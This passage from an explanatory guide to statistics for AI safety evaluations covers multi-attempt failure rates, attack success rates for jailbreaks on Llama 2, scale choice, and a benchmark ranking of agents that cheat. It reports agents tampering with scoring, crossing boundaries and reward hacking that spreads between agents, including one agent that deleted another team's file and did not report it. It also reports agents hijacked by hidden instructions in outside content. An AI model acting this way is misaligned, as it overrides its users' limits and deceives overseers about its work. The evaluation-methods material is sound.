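This has the same form as the four-parameter model, with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 97% for the judge in the example. The guessing and slip parameters can therefore account for errors that affect every model equally, but the analyst can't tell these errors apart from the models' own inconsistency. If the judge is biased against one model on every prompt, that model gets a lower ability estimate, and its pattern of passes and failures may look normal. Before removing a prompt because it discriminates poorly, the tester should have people read some of the responses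 to it.

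## When does a correctly calculated comparison still mislead?

Even when a tester pairs the prompts, accounts for shared templates and corrects the judge's mistakes, a comparison can mislead if the two rates measure different things. For example, one rate may count failures in one attempt and the other failures in fifty, or one may measure a model's behaviour with web search and the other without it. More data would narrow the interval but would not make the rates comparable.

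### One attempt or fifty

Suppose models E and F each fail on 2% of single attempts. E has a 2% chance of failing on every prompt. F fails 40% of the time on 5% of the prompts and never fails on the rest. The models look very different if the tester counts a prompt as failed when any of several attempts fails:

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts with a failure, model E | Prompts with a failure, model F |
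|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 5.0% |

A prompt with failure probability q fails at least once in K independent attempts with probability 1 − (1−q)ᴷ. The K-attempt rate is the average of this probability over all prompts. The probability rises more slowly as q increases, so for a given average q, the K-attempt rate is highest when every prompt has the same q. A single-attempt rate of 2% is therefore compatible with any 50-attempt rate from 2% (if all failures come from prompts that fail every time) to 64% (if every prompt fails 2% of the time).

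The order of two models can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. If F failed 60% of the time on its weak prompts, it would be worse than E on one attempt (3% against 2%) but far better over 50 attempts (5% against 64%).

A tester who ran each prompt n times can estimate the rate for any K up to n. If a prompt failed f times, the share of possible sets of K runs that include a failure is

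1 − C(n−f, K) / C(n, K).

If a model fails once in ten runs, the estimated chance of at least one failure in five attempts is 50%. Putting the observed 10% failure rate into the earlier formula gives 41%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. When the number of attempts, K, is larger than the number of runs, n, the estimate depends on an assumed distribution of failure probabilities. For model A, two distributions that fitted five runs equally well gave estimates of 37% and 58% for a million attempts.

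The right number of attempts depends on how the model is used. An ordinary user usually asks once, while an attacker can keep trying until the developer blocks the account. In competition data from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company's public record of its safety tests, 2.8% of attempts (157,308 of 5.7 million) broke a model's safeguards, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

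The tracker's benchmarks also differ in the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical misuse is a single-attempt rate. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 94.3% over 15 attempts for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on a test of whether hidden instructions in outside content can hijack an agent. If this is the share of cases with at least one success in 15 attempts, the average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

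### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that the judge counts as harmful. Here a 1 means the attacker succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates support a claim about safety if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

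To define the quantity, the tester must state what counts as success, which population of requests the test represents, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to combine several attempts into one result. The paper likens a mismatch in these definitions to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair at any sample size.

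The main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged the one that looked most harmful. For the second, they judged a single response per request. If each response to a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The two rates therefore can't show which attack is more effective.

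Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own test on two Llama 2 models, with 100 requests, 49 sampling settings and 49 responses per request in each setting. The single-response rate stayed at about 20% in nearly all settings, but the rate over 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. In the more random settings, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These small chances add up over 49 attempts, as they do for model E.

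An attack can also look more effective than the unmodified request because it was given more attempts. One large study compared 17 attacks, each given about 50 attempts, with a baseline of one response to the unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts, it reached 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of the other attacks had scored below 60%.

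Giving two attacks the same number of attempts doesn't always make the comparison fair, because one may need far more computing for each response, or access to the model's internal weights. A developer who wants to know which attack is the greater threat may prefer to compare them when both use the same resources.

The second condition fails if the "harmful" requests are not harmful. The same study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so a high success rate in this category is weak evidence that the models were unsafe. The condition also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

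### Percentage points or log-odds

Two people can also read the same pass rates differently because they use different scales. Suppose a developer adds the same safeguard to a weak model and a strong one. The weak model's pass rate rises from 50% to 60%. The table shows this change with two possible results for the strong model:

| Change in pass rate | Percentage points | Log-odds | Share of failures removed |
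|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 20% |
| Strong model, 95% to 98% | 3 | 0.95 | 60% |
| Strong model, 95% to 96.6% | 1.6 | 0.41 | 32% |

If the strong model reaches 98%, the safeguard helped the weak model more in percentage points and the strong model more in log-odds. If it reaches 96.6%, the effects are equal in log-odds, so an analyst using a mixed-effects logistic model would find no interaction between the safeguard and the model, while an analyst working in percentage points would find a large one. Anyone claiming that a safeguard "works better" on one model therefore needs to name the scale.

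An interaction doesn't depend on the scale if the first model has the higher pass rate without the safeguard and the second has the higher pass rate with it. Log-odds always rise with the pass rate, so the order reverses in log-odds too.

Percentage points are usually the better scale for expected harm, which is the number of requests times the chance of failure times the average harm per failure. If each model receives a million similar harmful requests, the safeguard prevents 100,000 failures in the weak model and 30,000 in the strong one (at 98%). If the strong model has ten times as many users and so receives ten times as many of these requests, the safeguard prevents 300,000 failures there.

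This changes when an attacker needs only one success. If every prompt has the same failure rate and the attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the weak model almost always fails at least once, with or without the safeguard. The safeguard lowers the strong model's chance of failing at least once from 92% to 64%. Percentage points still suit expected harm here, but the analyst has to apply them to the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts.

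Differences in percentage points also carry over badly from a hard test to everyday use. If a model fails half of the test prompts but only 1% of ordinary requests, a 10-point improvement on the test can't recur in everyday use. The same change in log-odds would reduce the everyday failure rate from 1% to 0.67%, and the same proportional cut in failures would reduce it to 0.8%. Either prediction could be wrong, so a developer who makes one should check it on ordinary requests.

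### One model name, different conditions

A model's name doesn't fix its behaviour. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, the study that tested GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website and through the API, also repeated the test with web search turned on. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| | SafetyBench, API | SafetyBench, website | Social bias, API | Social bias, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
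| Without search | 88.5% | 85.9% | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| With search | 80.6% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 75.9% |

Without search, the website scored 2.6 points below the API on SafetyBench, but with search it scored 3.8 points above. Both gaps were statistically significant in separate exploratory tests (p = 0.025 and p = 0.003). Because the order of the two versions reverses, the finding holds on any scale. The researchers tested each version as users find it, without matching system prompts or moderation, so the results can't identify which component is responsible for the differences.

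Instructions can matter more than the interface. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The average cheating rate was 33.0% with no instruction against cheating and 8.5% with the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. The rate rose for four models, but each model ran each task only once per condition. A rise in one model would be significant by McNemar's exact test only if at least six tasks changed in the same direction.

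Test conditions also include what an agent sees during the test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When the agents' shared record of work was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An analyst should treat each such network as a cluster, because its agents influence each other and their results are not independent.

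Testers must also match or report reasoning effort. In the HiBayES agent example, more effort helped o3-mini but not o1 on hard tasks, so their ranking could depend on the effort level.

For models with downloadable weights, scores also depend on which company runs the model. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined quality score and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. These ranges probably exaggerate the real differences. If all 19 versions were identical, the best and worst scores would typically differ by 3.7 standard deviations, so noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 points would produce a 9.5-point range. Repeated runs on each host would show how much of the range comes from real differences between hosts.

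Hosts can change a model without telling the tester. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve a compressed version without saying so. With closed models, the site's operators can't check whether the provider adds other processing or tools. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also set different limits on how much text a model can handle, and a low limit could cut short a long agent test.

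Giving every model identical settings isn't always fair either. The French site at first ran open models without a system prompt, but one of them, Chocolatine, needed its own system prompt to perform comparably. A buyer choosing between two products should test each as its provider supplies it, while a researcher who wants to know why two models differ has to hold more constant. For example, Llewellyn and colleagues compared the security of two model architectures using models with the same training data or similar mathematical ability.

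### What Gray Swan's ranking can support

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A 1 means the agent cheated, so low scores are good. Scores for the 20 models range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

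According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario and then averages the 25 shares. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant. News reports that Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios can't be right, because a single scenario is 4% of the total.

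More runs add little if an agent behaves the same way each time it meets a scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as an interval from 139 independent runs. The other models' scores could be less precise. In the extreme case, where a model always or never cheats in a given scenario, 25 scenarios give only 25 independent results. The table shows how large a gap between two models must be, in percentage points, to be significant at the 5% level:

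| Models | Observed gap | Gap needed with 139 independent results | Gap needed with 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 7.2 | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 10.6 | 7.9 | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | 11.6 | 27.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 21.1 |

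These figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for the lowest scores, and do not account for pairing. If two models tend to cheat in the same scenarios, a paired analysis could detect smaller gaps. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can at least pair the models by environment.

The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would differ significantly even if each of the 11 environments counted as only one independent result. The order of the six best models, which scored between 0.8% and 4.1%, is much less certain. Even with the smaller of the two error estimates, a test would need about 60 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.3 points between Astra and Opus 5.5.

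Whether models in the middle of the ranking differ significantly depends on how many pairs are being compared. A buyer who had already narrowed the choice to Astra and Gemini 4 Neon could use the table as it stands. But 20 models form 190 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them nearly doubles the gap needed for significance. Neither the difference between Astra and Neon nor the difference between the two Gemini 4 models would then be significant, even with 139 independent results.

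The ranking also applies only to this kind of misbehaviour and these conditions. Google's newest models were among the strongest on the test of hidden instructions. Kouremetis's stricter instructions changed the average cheating rate by 24.5 points, more than most of the gaps in the table, so a company that gives its agents different instructions could see a different ranking.

### A checklist for reported comparisons

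Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring, check that the prompts fit the definition and report the judge's performance for each model. In their comment to NIST, the researchers at Princeton University add the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. The table combines these requests with the problems covered so far:

| What to look for | Warning sign |
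|---|---|
| The definition of a pass or failure | The test counts harmless answers as failures, or minor and catastrophic failures equally |
| The judge's error rates for each model | The report gives only an overall accuracy |
| The source of the prompts | Nobody says which wider population they represent, or the models answered different ones |
| The number of prompts, templates or scenarios, and runs of each | The report gives only the total number of responses |
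| The number of attempts behind each result | One rate covers a single attempt and the other the worst of many |
| The model version, date, host, system prompt, tools, reasoning effort and safeguards | The report gives only the model's name |
| An interval for the difference between the models | Each model has its own error bar, or the interval ignores templates |
| The number of models and tests compared | The report shows only the significant differences |
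| The failure rates themselves | The report gives only a ratio, an odds ratio or a rank |
| The person or company that chose and paid for the test | The developer selected the benchmark after seeing the results |

Testers can help readers most by also reporting the result of every run, labelled by prompt, template and condition. Readers can then calculate a paired interval, switch between percentage points and log-odds, or estimate the rate for a smaller number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.
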